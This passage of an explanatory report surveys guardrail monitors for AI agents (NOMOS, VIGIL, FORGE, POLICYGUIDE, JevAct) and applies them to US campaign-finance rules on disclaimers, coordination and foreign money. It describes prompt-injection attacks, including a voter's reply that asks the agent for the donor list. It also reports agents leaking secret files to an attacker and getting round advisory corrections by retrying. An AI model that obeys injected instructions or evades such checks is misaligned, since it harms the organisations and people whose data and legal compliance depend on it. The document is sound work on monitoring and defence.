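Writing gates by hand is slow when a policy is long. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model extract candidate rules from the policy text, then used ordinary code to check the rules for defects before enforcing them. The model turned an instruction to authenticate customers before doing anything else into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two tools that perform it. A super PAC's rule would have the same defect if it required a lawyer's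 approval for every outgoing message, because the agent couldn't send the lawyer a request for approval. The code repaired or rejected 37 percent of the candidate rules for the airline and 13 percent for a retailer.

While the agent runs, NOMOS takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims, and makes each decision in microseconds. The share of database changes that broke the encoded rules fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the retailer. On the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads, NOMOS stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 79.2 to 70.8 percent.

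### Rules about what came before

A series of tool calls can break a rule even if each call is permissible. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes self-driving car software that estimates the camera's motion and uses the estimate to pick out moving objects. Each call looks correct, but the next step uses the estimate before anything has validated it. The violation is the missing validation, so inspecting any single call could not reveal it.

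VIGIL converts the agent's tool calls into a list of events and replaces the rule's general terms with the actual items involved. A constraint solver then determines whether the next call would break the rule. A similar rule could require an agent to look up a polling place before texting a voter the address of that same place. VIGIL checks obligations that depend on a later step only when the run ends, so an agent that ran until election day would need a separate clock for reports due the next day.

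Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 labelled runs. It caught 95.8 percent of the violations, and 89.6 percent of its alarms were correct. They then applied it to 216 runs of software packages from companies including NVIDIA and Databricks, and confirmed violations in 34.

The order of events doesn't show which ones influenced an action. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with an arrow from each event to any later one that may depend on it. Its rules use Datalog, a database query language. One rule blocks an outgoing message if it depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Suppose a voter replies to a campaign text with instructions to send back the donor list. The reply is untrusted and the list is sensitive, so FORGE could block the agent's answer without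 recognising the trick.

For each proposed action, FORGE finds the message that led to it and waits until the graph is up to date. It then collects facts about the action, the user's identity and the relevant history, and derives everything the rules imply from them. A denial overrides a permission, and if the rules produce neither, a default applies. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that no action the rules deny will run, as long as every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate.

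Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false. If a candidate's manager asked for an ad over lunch and nobody logged the request, the system would conclude that there was no request. A rule could instead require a signed statement that no contact took place, and refer the ad to a person if the statement is missing. The software would then not treat a missing record as evidence that no contact took place, though it still couldn't detect a false statement.

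In FORGE's tests, an agent with only a written warning against leaking data sent top-secret files to an attacker in all five trials, while an agent with FORGE sent none. On AgentDojo, adding FORGE to a prompting defence cut successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 percent, but also lowered completion of ordinary tasks from 83.7 to 62.5 percent. On τ²-bench, by contrast, average success across three leading models rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on the airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on the retail tasks, and the median decision took less than a millisecond.

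### Fixed code and model judges

Code can confirm that a lookup happened, but it has more trouble determining whether a customer really agreed to something. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a second language model, the verifier, for such decisions. The system turns a policy into a flowchart before deployment. Each time the user speaks, the verifier reads the conversation, finds the first step that the agent hasn't completed, and prompts the agent to complete it.

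With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, the share of tasks solved in all four attempts rose from 42 to 62 percent, averaged over airline, retail and telecom tasks. Most of the gain came from telecom, where the share rose from 19 to 61 percent, because its policy requires long troubleshooting procedures in a fixed order. The system's corrections are only advisory, so an agent can make a forbidden change by ignoring the correction and immediately trying again.

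Kang and colleagues also compared guards on the 50 airline tasks. Some tasks required the agent to refuse a forbidden change, and others required it to complete a permitted one.

| Guard | What decides | Success when a change was forbidden | Success when a change was permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The agent alone | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| ToolGuard | Fixed code at each change | 96.9% | 21.2% |
| PolicyGuard | A model at each change | 100% | 44.2% |
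| PolicyGuide | A model following the flowchart | 97.9% | 58.7% |

These are averages over single attempts. The fixed code prevented most forbidden changes but halved the agent's success at permitted ones, while the models improved on both. This result covers only one set of code guards, however, and NOMOS's gates preserved or improved task success in the same domain. Models are also slower to run. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt PolicyGuard for comparison, it made conversations take 74 percent longer on average.

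Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, reports less favourable results for models that judge finished conversations. Im ran 2,160 airline and retail conversations and had a model pass or fail each transcript. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time when asked twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2 percent of the time. Human annotators found 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change, and the judge passed at least 10 of them. A stronger model passed six. When given the policy document, the stronger model failed all 11, but it also failed most of the correct conversations.

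Simple code caught all 11 by comparing whether a change was supposed to happen with whether one did. But it took the expected outcome from the benchmark's answer key, which a deployed monitor would not have. This result mainly shows that a judge can miss a plain violation when the conversation reads well.

Im also tested checks that ran before each change, but they didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. The checks rejected valid requests because they worked from a summary that left out details such as the customer's authentication and the order's status. An election monitor could fail in the same way if it received only a description of an ad whose disclaimer is in the image.

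### The disclaimer rule in full

No published monitor appears to encode election law. The systems above enforce company policies, security rules and traffic laws. Other researchers have encoded statutes for purposes other than supervising agents. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) describes Catala, a programming language for statutes that exposed a bug in France's official family-benefits software. *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) encodes parts of the Italian Criminal Code to help lawyers and judges explore possible verdicts.

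The federal "paid for by" rule, 11 CFR 110.11, would be a good place to start. Its text, in eCFR's *Communications; advertising; disclaimers*, requires a disclaimer on every public communication by a political committee, which includes a super PAC. That covers ads that don't urge a vote, so for a super PAC the monitor can skip the question of express advocacy. Suppose a super PAC named Lakeshore Votes wants its agent to place a banner on a news website, without any candidate's authorisation. The rule breaks down into these conditions:

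| Condition | Where the monitor looks | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A political committee is paying | The committee's registration | None |
| The ad is a paid placement on another's website, device, app or ad platform | The ad order | None |
| No candidate or candidate's committee authorised it | A statement from staff | The monitor can't verify it |
| The disclaimer gives the payer's full name and a permanent street address, phone number or website | The text in the ad | Wording may vary |
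| It states that no candidate or candidate's committee authorised the ad | The text in the ad | Wording may vary |
| Readers can see it without clicking | The ad's format | None |
| The letters are readable and contrast with the background | Measurements of the image | Safe harbours settle many cases |
| Readers won't easily overlook it | The layout | Open texture |

The safe harbours for size and contrast make the rule much easier to program. Letters at least as large as most of the other text are large enough. Black text on white has enough contrast, and so does any combination with at least as much contrast as the ad's largest text. An ad that falls outside either safe harbour may still be legal, so the monitor should refer it to a person instead of blocking it. Placement has no safe harbour, but the super PAC's lawyer can approve a few standard layouts in advance.

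```
check_disclaimer(ad, records):

  if ad.payer is not a political committee
     or ad.channel is not paid internet placement:
       return REFER, "another part of the rule may apply"

  if records.candidate_authorisation is not "none":
       return REFER, "authorisation unknown or claimed"

  complete = ad.text includes "paid for by" + records.full_name
         and ad.text includes a listed address, phone or website
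         and ad.text includes "not authorized by any
             candidate or candidate's committee"

  if not complete:
       if ad has a shortened disclaimer:
            return REFER, "check whether the short form is allowed"
       return BLOCK, "add the standard disclaimer"

  if the reader must click to see the disclaimer:
       return BLOCK, "show it in the ad"

  if it appears in a video for less than 4 seconds:
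       return BLOCK, "show it for longer"

  if size and contrast are within the safe harbours
     and ad.layout is on the approved list:
       return ALLOW

  return REFER, "a person should judge readability"
```

The agent's first draft of the banner has no disclaimer, so the monitor blocks it and returns the standard text: "Paid for by Lakeshore Votes, 12 Pier Road, Milwaukee, and not authorized by any candidate or candidate's committee." The agent adds this text in black on white, in an approved layout and at the same size as the rest of the text. The monitor then allows the banner. If the agent had used pale grey letters with less contrast than the headline, the monitor would have referred the banner to a person.

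The check is stricter than the law about wording. The rule prescribes what the disclaimer must convey, but the code requires a sentence that follows sample wording in the FEC's *Advertising and disclaimers*. The code would block a clear paraphrase even though it might be legal. This is a minor problem, because the agent can add the standard sentence and try again at once.

Short ads are harder to check because the full disclaimer, at 115 characters, won't fit in a 90-character search ad. The rule allows a shortened version if the full one won't fit or would take up more than 25 percent of the ad. The short version must still state who paid and let the reader reach the full text with one action, such as a click. In *Interpretive Statement Regarding Reg 2011 02 Internet Disclaimers*, FEC commissioners Dickerson and Trainor call this a bright-line test and a safe harbour. Code can easily measure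 25 percent, but the lack of space must also be "intrinsic to the advertising product or medium". Otherwise, an agent could design tiny ads to avoid the full disclaimer. The pseudo-code therefore refers these ads, though a lawyer could replace that step with a list of ad formats that qualify.

Text messages, which the example agent sends most often, aren't in the FEC guide's list of public communications. The list includes phone banks and "any other form of general public political advertising", so someone has to decide whether that phrase covers mass texts. The monitor can refer the first text to a lawyer and apply the answer to the rest. The hardest condition to check is authorisation. If the manager did ask for the banner over lunch, the monitor will have allowed an ad with a correctly formatted but false disclaimer.

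### Methods for vague predicates

Approved layouts work for the "easily overlooked" standard because the super PAC can choose from a small set of designs. The wording of ads varies too much to approve in advance, so a test such as Chief Justice Roberts's "no reasonable interpretation" needs another method.

One option is to reason from past cases. Heydari and Leowald explain a theory by the philosopher John Horty, in which each decision ranks the reasons on either side. If a court holds that a moped is a vehicle because it is fast and dangerous, even though people ride it for fun, then danger outranks recreation. A later court must also ban a motorised scooter that presents the same danger. It may not ban a child's tricycle, because recreation is the only reason that applies. An ambulance introduces a reason that no court has weighed, so the court may decide either way, and its decision will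 bind later ones.

The court's decision on the campaign ad "Wedding" gave more weight to the ad's focus on a pending issue and its request to contact senators than to its naming of a candidate shortly before an election. A monitor could therefore treat a new ad with the same features as not being express advocacy. If the new ad also attacked the senator's character, the decision wouldn't settle how to classify it, and the monitor would refer the ad for review. A person or a model would still have to identify the relevant features of each ad, and a court might describe them differently.

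Another approach is to keep several readings of a term. Italian law distinguishes snatch theft from robbery partly by how closely the stolen object was attached to the victim's body, which nobody can define exactly. Dovier and colleagues list several levels of attachment, and their solver produces a separate set of conclusions for each. New evidence can eliminate some of these sets, as when a photograph showing a gap between a handbag and its owner's waist rules out the closest level of attachment. An election monitor could allow an ad that is legal on every plausible reading, block one that is illegal on all of them, and refer the rest to a lawyer. The result depends heavily on who chooses the readings, because a single far-fetched one would send many ordinary ads for review.

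A model can also estimate the probability that a predicate is true. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, which uses code to check facts in tool records and a model to answer questions about the conversation. The model returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. Before a database change, JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5 percent or less.

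Roberts's test could use the same threshold. The question would be whether a reasonable person could read the ad as anything other than an appeal to vote. The monitor would classify the ad as express advocacy only if the model gave "yes" a score of at most 5 percent, which decides debatable cases in the speaker's favor, as Roberts intended. A super PAC more worried about missing a reporting deadline might choose a higher threshold and report more of its ads. Either way, it would have to test the model on ads that courts or the FEC have already classified, because a score of 5 percent may not mean a 5 percent chance.

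With JevAct, all eight agents tested on telecom tasks solved more problems in all three attempts, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. On airline tasks, where the system mostly checks whether a policy permits a change, four of six agents improved by this measure and two got worse. After rejecting two drafts of the same change, JevAct lets the third through unchecked to avoid blocking the agent forever. A monitor for election law should refer that third draft to a person.

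## Coordination between outside spenders and campaigns

In the disclaimer check, the monitor had to rely on the super PAC's statement that no candidate had authorised its banner. Coordination rules depend on the same kind of hidden fact, and a mistake is more serious because it can turn the whole price of an ad into an illegal contribution. The test for ads and other messages is in a long but simply structured Federal Election Commission regulation, 11 CFR 109.21.

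### The rule as a formula

The regulation's text, in eCFR's *What is a “coordinated communication”?*, reduces to this:

```
coordinated(message) =
      an outsider pays for some or all of it
  AND it meets at least one content standard
  AND it meets at least one conduct standard
  AND no safe harbour applies
```

A message meets the payment test if an outsider pays for it, meaning anyone other than the candidate, candidate's committee or party committee with which it was allegedly coordinated. A message paid for by a super PAC therefore always meets the test. The content standards concern what a message says and where and when it appears. The conduct standards concern dealings between the payer and the campaign.

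The last line of the formula is a simplification, because the safe harbours work in different ways. One protects a campaign's answers to questions about policy, so the super PAC's agent may ask where the candidate stands on tariffs as long as the reply doesn't discuss campaign plans. Another lets a candidate appear in an ad endorsing somebody else. A third lets a car dealer who runs for Congress keep advertising the dealership, if the ads resemble the old ones and don't promote the candidacy. The firewall safe harbour, which matters most for software, can make every conduct standard inapplicable.

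### What the message says and when it appears

A message meets the content test if it is any one of these:

- an electioneering communication, the category of broadcast, cable and satellite ads that name a federal candidate shortly before an election
- a public communication that republishes a campaign's own material
- a public communication that contains express advocacy
- a public communication that names a candidate or party, in the right place and within a set period before an election
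- a public communication that is equivalent to express advocacy under Chief Justice Roberts's test

Public communications include broadcasts, newspapers, billboards, mass mailings and phone banks. Internet messages count only if someone pays to place them on another person's site or platform, so this regulation doesn't cover emails or unpaid posts.

The standard based on names and dates leaves a monitor much less to interpret. An ad that names a House or Senate candidate meets it by appearing in the candidate's district or state in the 90 days before a primary or general election, whatever else it says. For the election of November 3, 2026, that period began on August 5. Michigan held its primary on August 4, so any public communication in the state that named a Senate candidate met the content test from May 6 until election day. A monitor there would have needed to determine whether an ad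 was express advocacy if it ran in April, but not during those six months, because express advocacy meets the test at any time of year.

For presidential candidates, the period starts 120 days before a state's primary and runs through the general election. Ads that name only a party can also qualify, but the dates depend on whom the payer coordinated with and whether it is a presidential election year.

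Republishing campaign material is a particular risk for an agent that makes media. A super PAC may learn facts from a candidate's website, but copying the candidate's video into its own ad can be an in-kind contribution. According to the FEC's committee guide *Coordinated communications*, paying to redistribute campaign material counts as a contribution by the payer even without coordination, apart from some listed exceptions. A monitor could compare each draft with the campaign's published photos and videos and hold any close match for a lawyer to review.

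### Dealings between the payer and the campaign

One conduct standard, "request or suggestion", applies when the campaign asks for an ad, or when the payer, such as a super PAC, proposes one and the campaign agrees. A second, "material involvement", applies when the campaign takes part in decisions about the ad's content, audience, medium, outlet, timing or size. A third, "substantial discussion", applies when the payer learns about the campaign's plans, projects, activities or needs in a discussion, and the information is material to the ad.

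Two more standards cover people and firms who have worked for both the campaign and the super PAC. A common vendor is a company that the super PAC hires to create, produce or distribute an ad, and that has done certain work for the campaign in the previous 120 days. The regulation lists nine kinds of work, including polling, fundraising, choosing audiences, buying advertising slots and building voter lists. The standard is met only if the vendor also uses or passes on campaign information that is material to the ad. A similar standard applies to people who were campaign employees or contractors in the previous 120 days.

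| Conduct standard | Dates and identities | Information flow | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request or suggestion | Does the speaker represent the campaign? | Did a request, or assent to a proposal, pass between them? | Was the remark a suggestion? |
| Material involvement | Does the person represent the campaign? | Did the campaign take part in a decision about the ad? | Was its part material? |
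| Substantial discussion | Does the speaker represent the campaign? | Did the payer learn of plans or needs? | Was the information material to the ad? |
| Common vendor | What work did the vendor do for the campaign in the last 120 days? | Did it use or pass on campaign information? | Was the information material to the ad? |
| Former employee or contractor | Did the person work for the campaign in the last 120 days? | Did the person use or pass on campaign information? | Was the information material to the ad? |

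Ordinary code can check most of the dates and identities against contracts, payrolls and FEC filings. These checks should come first, because a negative result can end the inquiry. A vendor that last worked for the campaign six months ago can't meet the common-vendor standard, which covers only the previous 120 days. The FEC guide counts those days back from "the purchase or public distribution" of the message, so a cautious monitor would test both dates. If a vendor finished polling for the campaign on June 1, and the super PAC bought an ad on September 20 to run on October 10, the gap is 111 days at purchase and 131 days at broadcast. The standards on requests, involvement and discussions have no 120-day cut-off.

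Information flows are harder to check. A monitor can trace them through systems that keep logs, but not through in-person conversations. It can at least keep the super PAC's agent from starting a conversation by blocking messages to any address that belongs to the campaign. Otherwise the agent might send a draft for comment, and a campaign aide might reply with approval.

The judgements depend mostly on whether information is "material", a term the regulation doesn't define. A list of the counties where the campaign is about to run out of money would almost certainly be material to a decision about where to advertise, while news that the campaign has changed its office caterer would not be. Many pieces of campaign gossip fall between these examples, and a monitor should refer those to a lawyer.

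Under the regulation, coordination requires neither an agreement, defined as "a mutual understanding or meeting of the minds," nor planned work together. Suppose a super PAC employee describes a planned ad to a campaign aide, who mentions that the campaign is short of money in two counties. The employee says nothing more about it and moves the ad to those counties. The conversation probably meets the standard for a substantial discussion, but a monitor that searched the log for promises or deals would miss it.

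If the only link between a super PAC and a campaign is a common vendor or a former employee, the candidate has not accepted a contribution and has nothing to report, but the super PAC has still made one. Because the penalties for careless hiring fall on the super PAC, it has more reason than the campaign to ask what else its vendor's software has been doing.

### Information from public sources

Every conduct standard except request or suggestion has an exception for public information. The standard is not met if the material information came from a publicly available source, such as a newspaper article, a speech, a press release or any public website. The exception depends on where the payer or vendor obtained the information, so it doesn't apply if the vendor heard a fact from the campaign, even if a newspaper had also published it.

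An AI agent can document more easily than a human consultant that it learned of a campaign's plans from a public source. It can save each page it reads, with the time, and link the page to the decision that relied on it. A consultant may struggle to prove months later that she read about the plans rather than hearing them from a friend.

Campaigns already use the exception to send messages to their allies. In a practice called redboxing, a campaign posts suggested themes and target audiences on its public website, often inside a red box, and outside groups make ads based on them. When the FEC adopted the conduct standards in 2003, it explained that a request addressed to the general public, such as one on a campaign's website, does not count as a request or suggestion. An agent could read these pages every few minutes and adjust its ads immediately. This would give the campaign much of the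 benefit of coordination, apparently without breaking the rule.

### One agent with two clients

Suppose a vendor, Tern Digital, runs an agent for several political clients. In September 2026, the agent analyses polls for a Senate candidate's campaign. It learns that the candidate is weak among voters under 35 in the north of the state, and that the campaign will stop advertising there on October 5 to save money. Neither fact is public. On October 1, the super PAC Lakeshore Votes hires Tern to place $80,000 of online video ads that name the candidate. The agent aims them at northern voters under 35 and starts them on October 5.

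Most of the formula is easy to apply. Lakeshore Votes is an outsider, the ads are paid placements that name a Senate candidate in the state within 90 days of the election, and Tern polled for the campaign within the last 120 days. The result depends on whether Tern used or shared the campaign's information, and whether that information was material.

If the agent keeps one memory for all its clients, and the log records that it retrieved the poll notes before choosing the audience, the ads are almost certainly coordinated. The notes determined who saw the ads and when, so they were material. The standard is met when the vendor uses the information, even if nobody at Lakeshore Votes read it. A company that acts through software is still the one acting, so Tern would have only a weak objection if it argued that the regulation mentions a vendor's owners, officers and employees but not its software.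 If the ads were coordinated, Lakeshore Votes has made an illegal contribution of $80,000.

Campaign information can also reach the super PAC in ways less visible than memory retrieval. Tern may have trained an audience-selection model on the campaign's poll responses, or kept a list of the headlines that worked best for the campaign. The common-vendor standard covers information the vendor "used previously" in serving the campaign, as well as information about the campaign's plans. A model trained on the polls could carry what they revealed into the super PAC's ads with no record in the log of the agent opening a poll file.

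Suppose instead that the agent starts the super PAC's job with an empty memory and uses only public data. It finds a published poll showing the weakness among young northern voters and a newspaper interview in which the campaign manager talks about pulling out of the north. It then picks the same audience and dates. These ads are not coordinated as long as nobody at the campaign asked for them, even though a voter could not tell them from the illegal ones.

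The case is harder if the agent remembers the private poll, searches for a public article that contains the same finding, and cites the article in its log. Tern could argue that it got the information from a public source. But the agent would not have run that search without the private poll, and the text of the regulation doesn't settle whether finding the article later makes the use permissible. A careful monitor would treat the search as a use of campaign information and refer the ads to a lawyer.

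### What a firewall has to stop

Tern can keep both clients if it sets up a firewall. Under paragraph (h) of the regulation, the conduct standards are not met if a vendor, former employee or political committee has designed and implemented a firewall that prohibits the flow of information between the people who serve the payer and the people who serve, or used to serve, the campaign. A written policy must describe the firewall, and the relevant employees, consultants and clients must receive a copy.

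Computer scientists have a precise version of this requirement, called noninterference. Let *s* be the information that Lakeshore Votes supplies, *p* the public information and *c* the campaign's private information, and let *A*(*s*, *p*, *c*) be the advertising plan that Tern's system produces. The firewall works if

*A*(*s*, *p*, *c*) = *A*(*s*, *p*, *c*′)

for every possible *c* and *c*′. In other words, changing the campaign's secrets never changes the super PAC's ads. A language model's output varies from one run to the next, so in practice the two sides of the equation are probabilities of producing each plan.

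Tern could test this by putting a made-up poll that shows weakness in the south in the campaign's files, then checking whether a trial plan for the super PAC also shifts toward the south. Passing a few such tests would not prove that nothing leaks. To prevent leaks, Tern can label each piece of information with its source and give the same label to anything the agent derives from it. The monitor then blocks any super PAC action that depends on information with the campaign's label. FORGE, the system that tracks dependencies between an agent's messages and actions, could enforce such a rule.

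Separating the software isn't enough, because the FEC wrote the safe harbour with people in mind. Two isolated memories won't satisfy it if the same account manager reads both clients' dashboards. Separating the staff also achieves little in practice if the teams share an agent that remembers everything, though the text doesn't clearly say so. Tern also loses the safe harbour if it never sends out the written policy. Its ads could still be legal, since the ordinary conduct standards require an actual flow of information, but Tern would have to argue the facts without that protection.

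Even with a properly documented firewall, the safe harbour doesn't apply if "specific information indicates" that material information about the campaign's plans, projects, activities or needs got through anyway. If a fault in a shared cache exposes the campaign's poll summary to the super PAC's agent on October 3, and the agent uses it to choose an audience, the log entry is specific information. The safe harbour then no longer covers those ads, and the common-vendor standard applies again. If the only evidence were that the super PAC's ads began on the day the campaign's stopped, Tern could fairly call the timing a coincidence.

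A monitor therefore has to check for entries that contradict "firewall in place" before each purchase, rather than store it as permanently true. Later investigators may still find contrary evidence that the monitor could not see, such as a text on an employee's phone. A firewall would probably fail in the lunch example too, because a manager who asks for ads has revealed what the campaign needs.

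### What changed for parties in June 2026

Until 2026, federal law also limited how much a political party could spend in coordination with its own candidates. A national party committee's limit ranged from $130,600 to $4,071,800 for a Senate candidate, depending on the state, and was at most $130,600 for a House candidate. On June 30 of that year, the Supreme Court struck these limits down by six votes to three in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*.

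Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that campaign money may be restricted only to prevent the exchange of donations for official acts, or the appearance of it. Defenders of the limits argued that without them a donor could evade the cap on gifts to a candidate by giving to the party, which would then pay for the candidate's campaign. Kavanaugh thought other laws dealt with this well enough. Donors still face limits on what they give to candidates, and those limits also cover earmarked gifts, which a donor directs a party to spend on a particular candidate. Parties must also disclose their donations and spending. He added that most states let parties coordinate with candidates largely as they like, and that no evidence of corruption by this route had emerged there. The Court overruled its 2001 decision upholding the limits.

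Justice Elena Kagan's dissent follows the money. A candidate can form a joint fundraising committee with the national party and 50 state parties, and a donor can write it a single cheque:

50 × $10,000 + $44,300 + $7,000 = $551,300

The donor may give the candidate at most $7,000 directly for a primary and general election together. In recent elections, state parties often passed their shares to the national party within a day or two. With the limits on coordinated party spending gone, the national party can spend nearly all of the money on the candidate's bills. The donor never has to mention the candidate when giving to the party, so the earmarking rule doesn't apply. Kagan also pointed to evidence in the case that a campaign made an ad by itself and sent the invoice to its party, which replied, "Received. Will process."

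The majority replied that a donor can hope for something in return without having struck a bargain, and that the party decides where the money goes. Kagan describes the transfers in detail, and Kavanaugh barely disputes her account. Kavanaugh's best evidence is the experience of the states, but corrupt bargains are hard to detect, so the absence of known cases may not mean much.

The ruling doesn't change the rules for the example super PAC. The majority wrote in a footnote that its decision doesn't address the limits on coordinated spending by outside groups, reasoning that parties have an especially strong interest in working with their candidates. Kagan noted that the majority had left those limits alone, but added that, given the Court's recent decisions, a reader "might reasonably beware". For now, a monitor must first establish who is paying, because an agent buying ads for a party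 is allowed to take instructions from the candidate's staff, but an agent buying the same ads for a super PAC isn't.

The National Republican Senatorial Committee moved to end its independent spending within hours of the ruling and planned to develop its voter contact directly with campaigns, according to Colorado Politics' *Democrats supercharge court fight after campaign finance ruling* (2026). It expected to pay as little as a thirteenth of its previous price for some television time, because broadcasters must offer candidates their lowest rate. Democrats were already suing to stop parties from getting that rate. Party staff are also likely to know more about candidates' private plans now. The conduct standards cover dealings with party committees as well as candidates, so a super PAC's agent should be as careful with emails to or from a party as with emails to or from a campaign.

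### Canvassing with a candidate's help

Outside groups may already coordinate door-to-door canvassing, an expensive activity, with candidates. In January 2024, Texas Majority PAC, a state committee that works to elect Democrats, asked the FEC about a plan to pay canvassers to read a script to voters and hand out literature, some of which might urge votes for federal candidates. The group would consult those candidates and expected to learn their private plans. It therefore conceded that the plan met the payment and conduct tests for coordination, leaving only the content test to decide.

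The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2024-01* (2024) concluded that Texas Majority PAC's canvass was not a public communication. The definition of that term doesn't mention canvassing, so the canvass would have to count as "general public political advertising". The commissioners reasoned that such advertisers typically pay to reach an audience somebody else has built, through a medium somebody else controls. The PAC would pick the voters itself, and its vendors had no more access to those voters than it did. The opinion also distinguished doorstep conversations from mass media.

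A separate regulation, 11 CFR 109.20, treats other coordinated spending as a contribution. The commissioners read it to cover only spending that isn't for communications. Neither regulation therefore covered the plan, because a canvass is a communication but not a public one. The opinion passed by four votes to two, after a draft that reached the opposite conclusion failed. Anyone whose activity is the same in all material respects may rely on the opinion.

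The opinion does not cover everything an agent might do around a canvass. The group makes an in-kind contribution if it gives a campaign the voters' answers for less than their market value, so a monitor should block an agent from automatically copying doorstep responses into the campaign's database unless the campaign pays market value for them. A super PAC's agent may also learn where a candidate needs help while planning a canvass and later use that information to buy ads, which are subject to the full coordination test. The safest design gives canvassing and advertising separate memories and staff.

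The commissioners' reasoning is also relevant to mass texts, whose status the disclaimer rule left uncertain. In 2022 the FEC decided that texts sent only to people who had signed up for them were not public communications, but the agent in the example texts people who haven't signed up. Like Texas Majority PAC, it chooses its audience from a voter file. However, it doesn't speak to them face to face, and the definition of public communications includes phone banks and mass mailings, whose senders often choose their audiences too. Until the FEC or a court decides, the super PAC would be wise to treat these texts as public communications and not involve the campaign in them.

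The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that favours stricter disclosure of political money, sued the FEC over the opinion on May 6, 2026. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) relies mainly on the statute, which treats spending "by any person" in cooperation with a candidate as a contribution. Congress made no exception for canvassing and did not limit the rule to public communications. The complaint also argues that the FEC misread its own regulation. Section 109.20 excludes spending on coordinated communications as defined in 109.21, but the FEC had just decided that the canvass wasn't one, so by the complaint's reasoning the exclusion didn't apply. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected a similar attempt to exempt coordinated spending that had some connection to unpaid internet posts.

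According to the complaint, groups quickly made use of the opinion. Turning Point Action publicly said it was coordinating its 2024 canvass with Donald Trump's campaign. News reports put the cost in nine figures, but the Campaign Legal Center found no report of it to the FEC by either side. Elon Musk's America PAC reported over $97 million of independent expenditures whose purpose included canvassing, but did not indicate whether it had coordinated any of them.

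In July, the FEC's *Defendant Federal Election Commission's Answer* (2026) denied that the opinion broke any law and argued that the court lacks jurisdiction and that the complaint states no valid claim. The Republican National Committee (RNC) asked to join the case on the agency's side. In a press release, the RNC (2026) stressed that the vote was bipartisan, that the AFL-CIO union federation had supported the request, and that groups across the political spectrum had since relied on the opinion. The RNC also argued that the FEC couldn't defend itself while it lacked a quorum. The FEC's *Defendant Federal Election Commission's Response to Motion to Intervene* (2026) didn't oppose the RNC's joining the case but rejected that argument, because the agency's lawyers may defend this kind of suit without a commissioners' vote.

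The Campaign Legal Center seems to have the better case on the wording of the statute and the regulation, but the court may never reach that question if it finds it lacks jurisdiction. In mid-August 2026, the FEC's list of filings showed no ruling on the RNC's request or on the opinion itself. If the court sets the opinion aside, a canvass that a super PAC plans with a candidate would probably become a contribution under section 109.20, and the super PAC's monitor would have to block coordination that it now allows.

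## Foreign money and foreign control

A super PAC that has no contact with any campaign can still break federal law if its money or instructions come from foreign nationals. The ban is in 52 U.S.C. 30121, and the FEC's detailed rules are in 11 CFR 110.20. The ban also covers state elections, so it applied to Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, which the FEC doesn't otherwise regulate.

### Who is foreign, and what the law bans

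The U.S. Code's *Contributions and donations by foreign nationals* defines which individuals are foreign nationals by their legal status, not by where they live. It exempts US citizens, lawful permanent residents (green card holders) and noncitizen US nationals, who are mainly people born in American Samoa. A student on a visa is therefore a foreign national even after ten years in Ohio. US citizens are exempt even if they live abroad or also hold another citizenship.

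A company is foreign if it was formed abroad or has its main place of business there, so a Delaware company with a Japanese parent normally counts as American. According to the law firm Steptoe, such a company may take part in elections if it uses money it earned in the United States and no foreign national helps make the decision.

| Who must obey | What the rule forbids | Fact that decides the case |
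|---|---|---|
| Foreign nationals | Giving money or anything else of value in connection with an election | The giver's citizenship or immigration status |
| Foreign nationals | Paying for independent expenditures or electioneering communications | The payer's status |
| Foreign nationals | Directing or taking part in an organisation's decisions about election activity | Who took part, and their status |
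| Everyone | Knowingly soliciting, accepting or receiving a foreign contribution | What the recipient knew |
| Everyone | Knowingly giving substantial assistance to foreign giving or spending | What the helper knew and did |

The word "knowingly" comes from the FEC's regulation (eCFR, *Prohibition on contributions, donations, expenditures, independent expenditures, and disbursements by foreign nationals*), not the statute, which makes it unlawful to accept foreign money. The bans on taking part in decisions and on substantial assistance also appear only in the regulation. The FEC treats these bans as ways of carrying out the statute, which forbids foreign nationals to contribute "directly or indirectly".

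Substantial assistance means active involvement in a transaction with the intent to help it succeed. If the vendor Tern Digital learned that a client was passing on a foreign company's money and still let its agent buy the client's ads, Tern would be at legal risk along with the client.

### What the recipient has to know

The rule for recipients is far easier to check than the rule for donors. An agent processing donations can't see a donor's citizenship, but the recipient rule depends on what the recipient was aware of, and the action log records much of that.

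A report to Congress by the FEC (2018) gives names to the regulation's three levels of knowledge:

- **Actual knowledge:** the recipient knows that the money comes from a foreign national.
- **Reason to know:** the recipient is aware of facts that would lead a reasonable person to see a "substantial probability" that it does.
- **Wilful blindness:** the recipient is aware of facts that would lead a reasonable person to ask, and doesn't make a reasonable inquiry.

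The regulation lists four facts that bear on the last two levels: the donor uses a foreign passport as identification, gives a foreign address, pays by cheque or wire transfer from a foreign bank, or lives abroad. The list is not exhaustive, so a committee that noticed a credit card from a foreign bank would be unwise to ignore it, even though the regulation doesn't mention credit cards.

The FEC's current guidance, also titled *Foreign nationals*, repeats a 1998 opinion that a surname on a cheque is not by itself a reason to ask about a donor's nationality. A language model screening donors might well be influenced by names anyway, so it is safest to withhold them from it.

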